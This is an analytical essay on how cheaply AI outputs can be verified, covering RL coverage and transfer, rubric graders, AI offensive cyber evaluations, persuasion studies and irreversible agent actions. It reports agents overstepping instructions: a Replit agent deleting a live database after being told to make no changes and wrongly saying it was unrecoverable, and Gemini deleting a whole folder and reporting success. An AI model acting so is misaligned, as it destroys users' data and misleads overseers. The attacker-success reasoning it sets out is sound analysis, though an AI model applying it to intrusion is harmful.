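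The numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. Pooling the two search tasks gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, but all the results come from a single small model. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that the base model could never solve a problem. Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had. Both models stopped benefiting after two searches, but the trained one used those searches to reach the right answer on more problems.

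### When coverage shrinks and when it grows

In July 2026, Zhou proposed that coverage shrinks because training can lose problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to find an answer. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, so the problem usually has no influence on training. Training on easier problems changes the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer.

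As a remedy, Zhou first runs the base model eight times on each training problem. If every attempt fails, the procedure keeps the model close to its original behavior on that problem instead of training it as usual. Zhou reports a pass@256 of 73.0% with this change, compared with 68.3% for ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model.

Zhou's figures need independent confirmation. On two benchmarks, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and one ordinary training run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, even though Zhou's run was far longer. Zhou also counts an average of 654 problems lost in the rarely solved group but only 201 lost overall.

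In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe another way to protect coverage, which is to make the penalty for a wrong solution larger than the reward for a correct one. Rewarding a common solution takes probability away from all the others, including rare correct ones, whereas punishing a wrong solution spreads its probability over the rest. They report better pass@k on five mathematical benchmarks.

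*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) found that coverage could rise or fall after training. After training on mathematics, pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics problems. On the BoxNet puzzle, which the base model seldom solved, the same training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one set of programming contests.

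They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. Such a strategy may not be new, because if the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its solutions, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in a sample of 16.

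The evidence therefore supports neither the claim that the base model sets a fixed ceiling nor the claim that training generally increases coverage. For a user who can't check answers, the rise in pass@1 matters more than whether either claim is true. She couldn't pick out the base model's one right answer among a thousand, so a model that gives it on the first try is more capable for her purposes.

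### From one checkable task to another

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which describes a way to train models to reason from expert demonstrations, calls training with verifiable rewards "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks". This constraint applies to the training problems, but the resulting skill may still help on tasks without a verifier.

Training on some checkable tasks can substantially improve a model's performance on others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports training Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. The model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on six outside benchmarks, four of which appeared after the researchers had collected the training data. On one benchmark of projects that take many hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one before the training.

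*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to find counterexamples that a program could check. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 83% to 88%. Training it only to imitate worked examples gave a score of 82%. The base model already formatted its GSM8K answers correctly, so better formatting can't explain the gain.

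In other studies, gains from training did not reliably carry over to other tasks. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), training on mathematics left the model's first answers to programming problems about as good as before, and the model did better only when it received feedback over several turns. Zhai and colleagues' search training did not change the number of mathematical problems solved. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematical problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

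Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a simplified model in which training changes how often a language model chooses each strategy. The change carries over to a new problem in proportion to its similarity c to the training problem:

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

Suppose a model attempts a new problem with a formula 60% of the time and by trying every case 40% of the time. Training on another problem, whose similarity to the new one is 0.5, has made the odds of using the formula on that problem 16 times higher. The odds on the new problem then rise by a factor of 4, so the model uses the formula 86% of the time. If the formula works on the new problem, the training has transferred successfully. If only trying every case works, the success rate falls from 40% to 14%.

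### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Skeptics ask whether the skill also appears where no automatic verifier exists. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this for conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward. Some runs used math problems with an answer key, and others used a reward model trained on human preferences, without an answer key. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests for which a judge model compares the answers with a reference model's.

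| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an answer key made the model much better at open-ended conversation, which is direct evidence of transfer. But training on mathematics worked far less well than training on conversation itself. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still fell short, reaching only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

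Part of the gain may come from basic habits such as answering the question and then stopping, because the starting model had no training as an assistant. But training it to imitate mathematical solutions raised its AlpacaEval score only to 5.2%, so not every kind of extra training produces the gain. The judge is itself a model, and a good reply to a short request is much easier to produce than a sound plan for a year-long project.

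Testing transfer to an uncheckable task is difficult because somebody has to judge the result. In practice, researchers can only study tasks that are possible to check once but impractical to check thousands of times in training. The olympiad proofs in prose come close to such a test because people graded them, but outsiders don't know whether training used a checker. METR's review of patches found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, which suggests that transfer can be partial.

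### Rubrics and model graders

Developers can also try to build a verifier for an open-ended task. An expert writes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "the summary uses the same revenue figure as the spreadsheet". A model then judges whether the output meets each criterion, and the fraction it judges as met can serve as the reward. This extends training to reports and presentations, but the training then depends on how accurately the model grades.

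*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) measured that accuracy on investment-banking tasks that take a banker about five hours on average. Two bankers independently marked 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements.

The researchers' grader, Gandalf, opens the finished files and can recalculate their figures. It had an F1 score of 0.864 for detecting unmet criteria, compared with 0.852 for the best existing grader. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that a grader catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. If both shares were 86.4%, Gandalf would accept about 113 of the 830 unmet criteria, or roughly one in seven, and reject about as many that the agent had met. A proof checker accepts almost no faults.

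Training against this grader could raise the error rate. The attempts in the study came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, which had not been trained against it. Such training would reward answers with any fault that the grader regularly misses, much as best-of-n favors answers that a reward model overrates.

The criteria also cover some qualities better than others. About a fifth mainly involve recalculating a figure, and another sixth mainly involve comparing a number with its source. Only 5% mainly concern disclosures and the strategic case for a deal. A model could learn to satisfy such a rubric and still recommend a bad acquisition, because the deal's outcome isn't known during training.

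### Wei's claim

Jason Wei's "verifier's law" (2025) holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He judges ease of verification by the five conditions described earlier, which include fast checks and graded scores. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. If he is right, improving the check for a task should also make it easier to train AI on that task.

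The record in programming and mathematics fits this claim well. So do Yin and colleagues' results, where training against a mathematics answer key improved the model's conversation less than training with a reward that measured conversation. The claim is about training on a task and leaves open whether that training transfers to other tasks, so it doesn't imply that tasks without a verifier will stay out of reach.

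Some results show that easy verification isn't enough for training with a pass-or-fail check, because the generator must already succeed now and then. A model that never guesses the prime factors of a very large number gets no reward to learn from, even though the factors are easy to check. Even at a success rate of one in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Graded scores can help by giving partial credit when a task allows it.

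Yin and colleagues' conversation training used no answer key, yet it improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on checked mathematical problems did. This result also challenges Wei's claim. A defender can answer that a reward model is fast, runs many times at once and gives graded scores, so it meets most of Wei's conditions. But if any usable reward makes a task verifiable, the claim predicts very little. A fair test would rate tasks on the five conditions before training, then compare how much performance on each improves for the same amount of computing.

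## How cheaply results can be checked in dangerous domains

Some dangerous tasks lack cheap, reliable verifiers, as the skeptical argument assumes, but others have them. Whether a task has one depends on what counts as success, who can check it, how much time and money a check takes, and whether anyone notices a failed attempt.

| Task | What counts as success | Who can check it | Time and cost of a check | Who notices a failed try |
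|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | An input makes the program misbehave | Anyone with a copy of the program | Seconds, almost free | Nobody else |
| Breaking into a network | The intruder gains access or control | The intruder, from the system's response | Seconds for most steps | Security staff, if they are watching |
| Biology and chemistry | A substance or organism behaves as intended | Trained people with a laboratory | Days to months, plus staff and materials | The experimenter, often without learning why |
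| Persuasion | Somebody changes their mind, gives money or acts | The persuader for a donation, a survey for an opinion | Minutes to weeks, and many people for a comparison | Usually nobody, unless the campaign is large |
| Long-range strategy | A goal comes about years later | Nobody until then | Years, usually with a single trial | Rivals, who may adapt |

### Software flaws and their repairs

If an input makes a program crash, the program has a fault, and a computer can confirm this in seconds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its AI Cyber Challenge around this kind of check. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them and repaired 43.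 They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues later put that number at 25 in *SoK* (2026).

Even a crude generator can find flaws when a crash reveals them. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, which uses no language model and instead feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because their inputs have to follow stricter formats. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which the researchers credit largely to the systems' language models.

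DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a flaw, a repair, a judgment on a bug report or a set of linked findings as a task, and reports that the teams spent $359,000 in total. That is about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted flaws, but the total also covered repairs and cases where several teams found the same flaw.

Checking for a crash has gaps. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran the program once discarded inputs that worked. A crash also doesn't show that an attacker can use the flaw to take control, and the competition did not require systems to show this.

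Repairs are harder to check, because a repaired program must still do everything else it did before. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general repair agents. One of them, Claude Code, produced repairs for 53 flaws that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's tests, but expert reviewers found 20 of those repairs wrong. The other agent's repairs passed the same checks for 57 flaws, and 26 were wrong. Some of the wrong repairs stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds instead of removing its cause. Claude Code's repairs cost about $120 to generate, but reviewing them took a person-week. In this case, the attacker's work takes much less effort to verify than the defender's.

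### A simulated company network

Breaking into a network takes many steps, and an attacker can check most of them by trying them, since a password either works or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps per run. By May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, later finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

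The standard estimators turn these counts into the following measures for three attempts.

| Model | One run succeeds | At least one of three (pass@3) | All three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 30% | 71% | 1% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 60% | 97% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | 30% | 0% |

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out this far ahead in nearly a fifth of such comparisons. The improvement is probably real, though, because the newer version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

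Pass@3 applies to an attacker who can restart on a fresh copy of the network, as the testers could. An attacker can't reset a real company's network, but one with a list of companies can try each of them once instead. At the April rate, single attempts on a hundred companies with networks as weak as this one would succeed about 30 times.

AISI's tests also supplied an oracle verifier, software that told each model whether it had completed the task (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). On other benchmarks, the researchers compared models with and without such feedback. Being allowed to resubmit added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without on hard exam questions, and 16.0 and 12.7 on SWE-bench Pro. They did not make this comparison for hacking, where feedback probably matters less because an intruder can usually tell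 whether she has gained control.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found that performance across seven models kept rising with the token budget, with no plateau observed. The cost of an attempt is modest. According to AISI figures reported in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a run using the full budget of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

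### Networks with defenses

The Last Ones starts with the intruder inside the network. It has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 probably has a true success rate of at least 78%, so an attacker would hardly need repeated sampling. Within each run, according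 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had expected the range to last much longer, but the result has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. One of the usual Windows protections was off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But the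 NCSC also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

Staying unnoticed is harder for an attacker to check than gaining access, because she can see that a login worked but not the alert on a defender's screen. In March 2026 the NCSC described attacks by models as noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on a set of open ranges and found that they left warning signals when defenses were active. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that overall ability rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But evasion barely changed, at 51% and 52%, and the newer model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

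This fits the idea that models improve fastest where success is easy to confirm, though one company's test can't establish it. An attacker can also create part of the missing signal by installing the same detection software and practicing against it, but she can't practice against the people who read the alerts. Evaluators have the same difficulty. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests against active defenders, but warn that these cost far more and depend on how skilled the defenders are.

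### Biology and chemistry

A model can propose a new molecule in seconds, but somebody has to make it and measure what it does. Generate-and-test can still work in medical research. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) used a model to design proteins that would attach to five targets. They filtered the designs by computer and tested fewer than a hundred per target in the laboratory. About 19% of the tested designs attached, with at least one success for each target. At that rate, eleven tests give a 90% chance of finding one that attaches.

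The search can start with many more candidates. For *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues generated and screened more than 36 million possible compounds by computer. They made 24, of which seven acted selectively against bacteria and two of those reduced infections in mice. Each check was slower than the one before, and trials in patients would take years more.

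An inaccurate predictor can still be useful as an early filter. Suppose only one design in 10,000 works. A 90% chance of finding one would require about 23,000 laboratory tests. If a computer model accepts every working design and only 1% of the others, the number falls to about 230, even though 99% of the designs it accepts don't work. Without a laboratory to catch those errors, the user would have a list of designs that almost all fail.

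Doing the laboratory work is a separate obstacle. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices, some of whom could use language models while the rest had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or about four people and five people respectively.

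With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a difference of up to about nine percentage points in favor of the internet group, or six in favor of the language-model group. A six-point advantage would make the language-model group's rate nearly double the internet group's. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the models of 2026. The trial is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked.

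The British government's account sounds more alarming. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. Both findings can be true, because help with single tasks may not be enough to get a beginner through a whole sequence of them. If a beginner has a 55% chance of success at each of five steps, she completes all five about 5% of the time. Raising her chance to 65% at every step would increase that to only about 12%.

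### Persuasion

A persuasive message can be tested by how people react to it, and some reactions, such as a donation or a click, are easy to record. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money. This is direct evidence about a worrying ability, so nobody has to infer it from results in mathematics. However, the participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas a stranger can ignore a message.

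Recording a reaction to a message is easy, but finding out which of two messages works better is harder. One run is enough to confirm a crash. By contrast, if one message gets donations from 5% of readers and another from 6%, a sender needs to try each on about 8,000 people for a good chance of detecting the difference. A large online platform can do this in minutes, but a person writing to a single official can't do it at all. Opinions are harder to measure than donations because they require surveys, and people who agree with a claim right after a conversation may have changed their minds again a month later.

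A learned score can replace some of these trials. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had models write several replies at each turn and used a reward model to pick the one it predicted would persuade most, which made the models more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, a drawback that would matter less to a dishonest campaigner than to an honest one.

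### Long-range strategy

A ten-year plan to take over a market or win a war takes years to test, and nobody can rerun the decade with a different plan. Even then, the result is weak evidence of how good the plan was, because luck also affects the outcome.

A planner can first test her ideas in a simulation or a war game. But if a simulator predicts each of ten successive reactions correctly 90% of the time, it gets the whole sequence right only about 35% of the time. Searching through more plans makes the problem worse, because the highest score may result from the simulator's mistakes, as happens with reward models. She can also use past events as a test, but a model's training data may already include their outcomes.

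A planner can still check parts of a long plan as she carries them out. Raising money, gaining access to an account and winning over an official all produce a visible result within days or weeks. If she can do each of these reliably, she has some of what she needs. But she can't check in advance whether these successes will together achieve the goal, especially when rivals respond to them.

### The premise taken apart

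The skeptic's claim that dangerous tasks lack cheap verifiers can support the conclusion only together with some further assumptions:

1. A dangerous task gives no quick and reliable sign of success.
2. No simulator, predictor or person can replace that sign.
3. Without such a check, a system is right too seldom to be useful.
4. A system that is seldom right is not dangerous.

Dangerous domains usually offer no quick sign that an attempt has worked. Software attacks are the clearest exception, because an attacker can soon tell whether she has gained access. Access is only a step towards harm, since she also has to avoid detection and know what to do with the system she controls, but much of the work can be checked quickly and easily.

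Simulators and predictors can be used in place of the real outcome, but they produce false positives. If 1% of a model's plans would work, and a simulator passes all of those and 10% of the rest, only about 9% of the accepted plans will work. This matters less to a pharmaceutical company, which can test the accepted candidates in a laboratory, than to a general who has to act on one plan and would have about a 91% chance of failure.

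The user can also act as the verifier, since an experienced hacker or chemist can often recognize a bad suggestion and ask for another, even if no program could score it. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted that a person steering the agent could improve its results on Zero Energy. Novices are much worse at recognizing bad suggestions, so the lack of an automatic verifier protects more against them than against experts. Training on other tasks might also make a model good at tasks that nobody can check, although the evidence for such transfer is uneven.

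An unreliable system can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. Pass@k better measures the threat from such an attacker. The assumption that unreliable systems are harmless comes from thinking about products, where pass^k matters because a company has many customers. A company would abandon a product with the 9% success rate above, but an attacker with twenty separate targets would succeed at least once about 85% of the time. This holds only if the attempts are independent and a failure neither warns the other targets nor gets the attacker caught.

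Some harms don't require precision. If a fraudulent message fools one reader in 10,000, sending it to a million people produces a hundred victims. Disrupting a service is also easier than running one, because many different faults will stop it. Other dangerous tasks are more like a proof, in which one wrong step ruins the result, and the skeptic's assumption is more plausible for those.

The argument is therefore weakest for finding software flaws and attacking poorly defended networks. A narrower version still holds for well-defended networks, because a model that breaks into a cyber range without defenders hasn't shown that it can stay hidden from a good security team. In biology and chemistry, success with code and proofs is weak evidence of whether a novice could carry out laboratory work. It is better evidence of what a well-equipped team could design, because that team can check its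 own results.

The argument no longer matters much for short-term persuasion, because researchers have measured that ability directly. It still matters somewhat for lasting changes in what a population believes, which take far longer to measure. It is strongest for long-range strategy, where solving a contest problem or breaking into a test network is only weak evidence of ability, and a poor track record would be as hard to establish as a good one.

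## Actions that cannot be undone

Generate-and-test depends on being able to reset after each failure. A programmer can delete a bad function and try again, but a long-range planner has no such reset. Without one, even a perfect verifier may detect a mistake only after the damage is done.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has twenty steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

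If the agent also has a perfect check and a reset after each step, and can try each step up to three times, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens once in 8,000 times (0.05^3). All twenty steps then succeed 99.75% of the time. The agent needs an average of only about 21 tries for the whole task. To be equally reliable without retries, it would have to get each step wrong only once in 8,000 times.

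The gain depends on the agent noticing and undoing every failure. If it misses or can't reverse a fifth of its failures, it completes the task only 81% of the time, and unlimited tries don't noticeably raise that figure.

### When a failure can end the attempt

An intruder who guesses a password wrongly can often guess again, but each failure may alert the defenders and end the attempt. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and d the chance that a failure ends the attempt. The chance P of eventual success is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of failing, going undetected and succeeding later:

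P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives

P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

If p is 5% and d is 50%, P is about 10%. With no detection and unlimited tries, success would be certain.

| Chance that a try succeeds (p) | d = 100% | d = 50% | d = 10% | d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% | almost 100% |

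This is the same formula as the ceiling set by false positives, with d in place of f, the rate at which a check accepts wrong samples. In both cases, the search ends at the first success or fatal mistake. An intruder with a 5% chance of success per try needs d below 0.6% to succeed nine times out of ten.

The formula treats p and d as constant. In practice, an intruder may learn from her failures, which raises p, and defenders may grow more suspicious, which raises d.

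### Traps in the theory of learning

Like generate-and-test, reinforcement learning theory often assumes that an agent can eventually recover from every mistake. It does this by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that this rarely holds for physical systems. A robot helicopter learning to fly can't recover from a crash on its own. Most exploration methods seek out unfamiliar states, so they may break the machine before they learn much.

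Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that an agent recalled at any moment be able to return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. The agent must also know which route to take back. Deciding whether any strategy meets this condition is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can handle, but it also rules out some safe strategies. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard ones.

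A trap is a group of states that an agent can't leave. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that traps are a danger to agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. If no course of action gives near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They count the second outcome as incapacitation.

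The proof depends on the agent trying every strategy again and again. If it gave up on one, it could miss an environment where one more try would bring maximal reward forever. Suppose one of these strategies destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time. Its chance of surviving n tries is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The chance of destruction rises with repeated tries in the same way that pass@k rises with k.

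The theorem applies to agents with unlimited time and an extremely broad guarantee. No deployed system has these, so the theorem doesn't predict that a particular agent will destroy itself. An agent can stay safe by not exploring when the risk seems too high, but then it may never find a better strategy.

An agent can also leave risky exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent of this kind that, in the long run, does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a related result for an agent that can also apply what it learns to similar situations. Its average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero, without any resets. Both results require a mentor who can be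 trusted not to cause a disaster, and for some new tasks no such person exists.

### Learning when to turn back

In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained one part of a system to perform tasks with simulated robots and another to return the robots to their starting positions. Before each action, the second part estimated how well it could reset the robot afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the system cancelled the action and began the reset.

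In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut outside resets by 78% without lengthening training. On a puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many outside resets. For a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and performed better in the end.

The component that estimates whether the robot can return must learn from experience, so it can miss a dangerous state early in training. The method also assumes that the robot can reach at least one of its best outcomes and still return. This assumption suits a robot that moves objects, but not an agent whose task is to send a payment or publish a report, because completing the task is irreversible.

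*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of software agents into four classes. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Effect of the action | Example | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Has an exact inverse | Renaming a file | Usually little |
| Allows only compensation | Charging the wrong customer | A refund, plus fees and lost time |
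| Allows no compensation | Sending a secret to a stranger | The harm remains |

The paper argues that only better tools, not better models, can make an action easier to undo, for example by delaying irreversible steps. This is true once the action has been taken, but a better model may avoid the mistake in the first place.

### How consistent agents are

τ-bench, the customer service benchmark for which Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, includes steps that an agent can't repeat. In its simulated shop, Yao and colleagues allow each pending order only one change or cancellation. An agent that changes an order before it has heard all of the customer's requests can't go back for the rest. The benchmark itself does have a reset, because every trial starts with a fresh database.

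If c of n trials of a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Six successes in eight trials give a pass^3 of 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the 75% success rate gives 42%, and on average this shortcut overestimates reliability.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2024, when GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single trial. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a later version of the benchmark and on a new Japanese version. On the English tasks, the open model Qwen3.5-397B completed 88.9% in retail and 86.7% in airline. On the Japanese tasks, Claude Fable 5 completed 84.5% in retail and 90.7% in airline. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores over three runs of each task, but not pass^k. An average of 88.9% could mean a pass^8 anywhere from 39%, if all the tasks are equally hard,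 to 88.9%, if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others.

The researchers also found that the benchmark's scoring gave some agents retries without penalty. When a model returned an empty answer or a malformed command, the software treated this as a technical fault and tried again up to three times. If the fault persisted, it excluded the trial from the score, although a real customer would have been left without an answer. When the researchers counted these trials as failures, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score on the airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

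Faulty tasks can make a reliable agent look erratic. In about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks, the goal was impossible or passing depended on chance, for example on which of several payment cards the agent picked. With two cards, a faultless agent would pass such a task half the time and have a pass^8 of 0.4%. *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

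*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to τ-bench, gave agents 97 banking tasks and a library of 698 documents to search for the rules. The best system completed 25.52% of the tasks in a single trial, and no system completed more than 13.40% in all four trials. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists higher scores on the banking tasks for newer models, up to 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, but these are not pass^k scores.

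The model with the best average isn't always the most reliable. On CAR-bench, another test of tool-using agents, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in single trials, 68% to 67%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead on pass^3, 58% to 53%.

*TAU manufacturing*, from the data company Toloka, reports the widest gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, completed 60% of the manufacturing tasks at least once in five runs but only 6% in all five. These results are preliminary and have no published error margins yet.

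### Destroyed data and mistaken payments

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. By his account, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The deletion was therefore reversible, but the agent didn't have that information when it acted. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

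Simulated tests have produced similar mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes airline tasks in which Claude Opus 4.1 bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment, or charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. The agent software in these runs had worked examples that included some of the test tasks, which gave it an unfair advantage. *TAU-bench Airline* records that the leaderboard's maintainers later removed that software's scores for this reason. The leak makes the scores unusable, but it doesn't explain the errors.

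Some newer benchmarks test whether agents stop before taking actions that cannot be undone. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, a transfer of $5 million failed only because the account held too little money. The models arguably did what the user had asked, but the user could have answered a question in a few seconds, and permanently deleted files may be impossible to recover.

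*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what happens when somebody wrongly tells an agent that its finished work contains an error. Across 365 tasks, agents sometimes damaged correct work in response, even when they had recognized evidence that it was correct. A system that draws independent samples only has to draw another if it rejects a correct one, but an agent that edits the same files throughout may overwrite the correct version.

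*SABER* (2026) judges coding agents by their actions and the state they leave a project in, so an agent can fail even if its final answer looks fine. Such scoring is not yet standard. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmarks it covers, including τ-bench, count an irreversible payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, and don't score whether the agent recorded a way to trace and repair it.

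### Ways to restore the reset

A sandbox is a separate environment where an agent can fail without affecting the real system. It allows unlimited tries, but somebody has to build it and keep it similar to the real system. *SABER* runs its tests in sandboxes and acknowledges that they don't fully reproduce the permissions, multiple users and long-running services of a real company. An agent may therefore succeed in the sandbox and still fail on the first real attempt.

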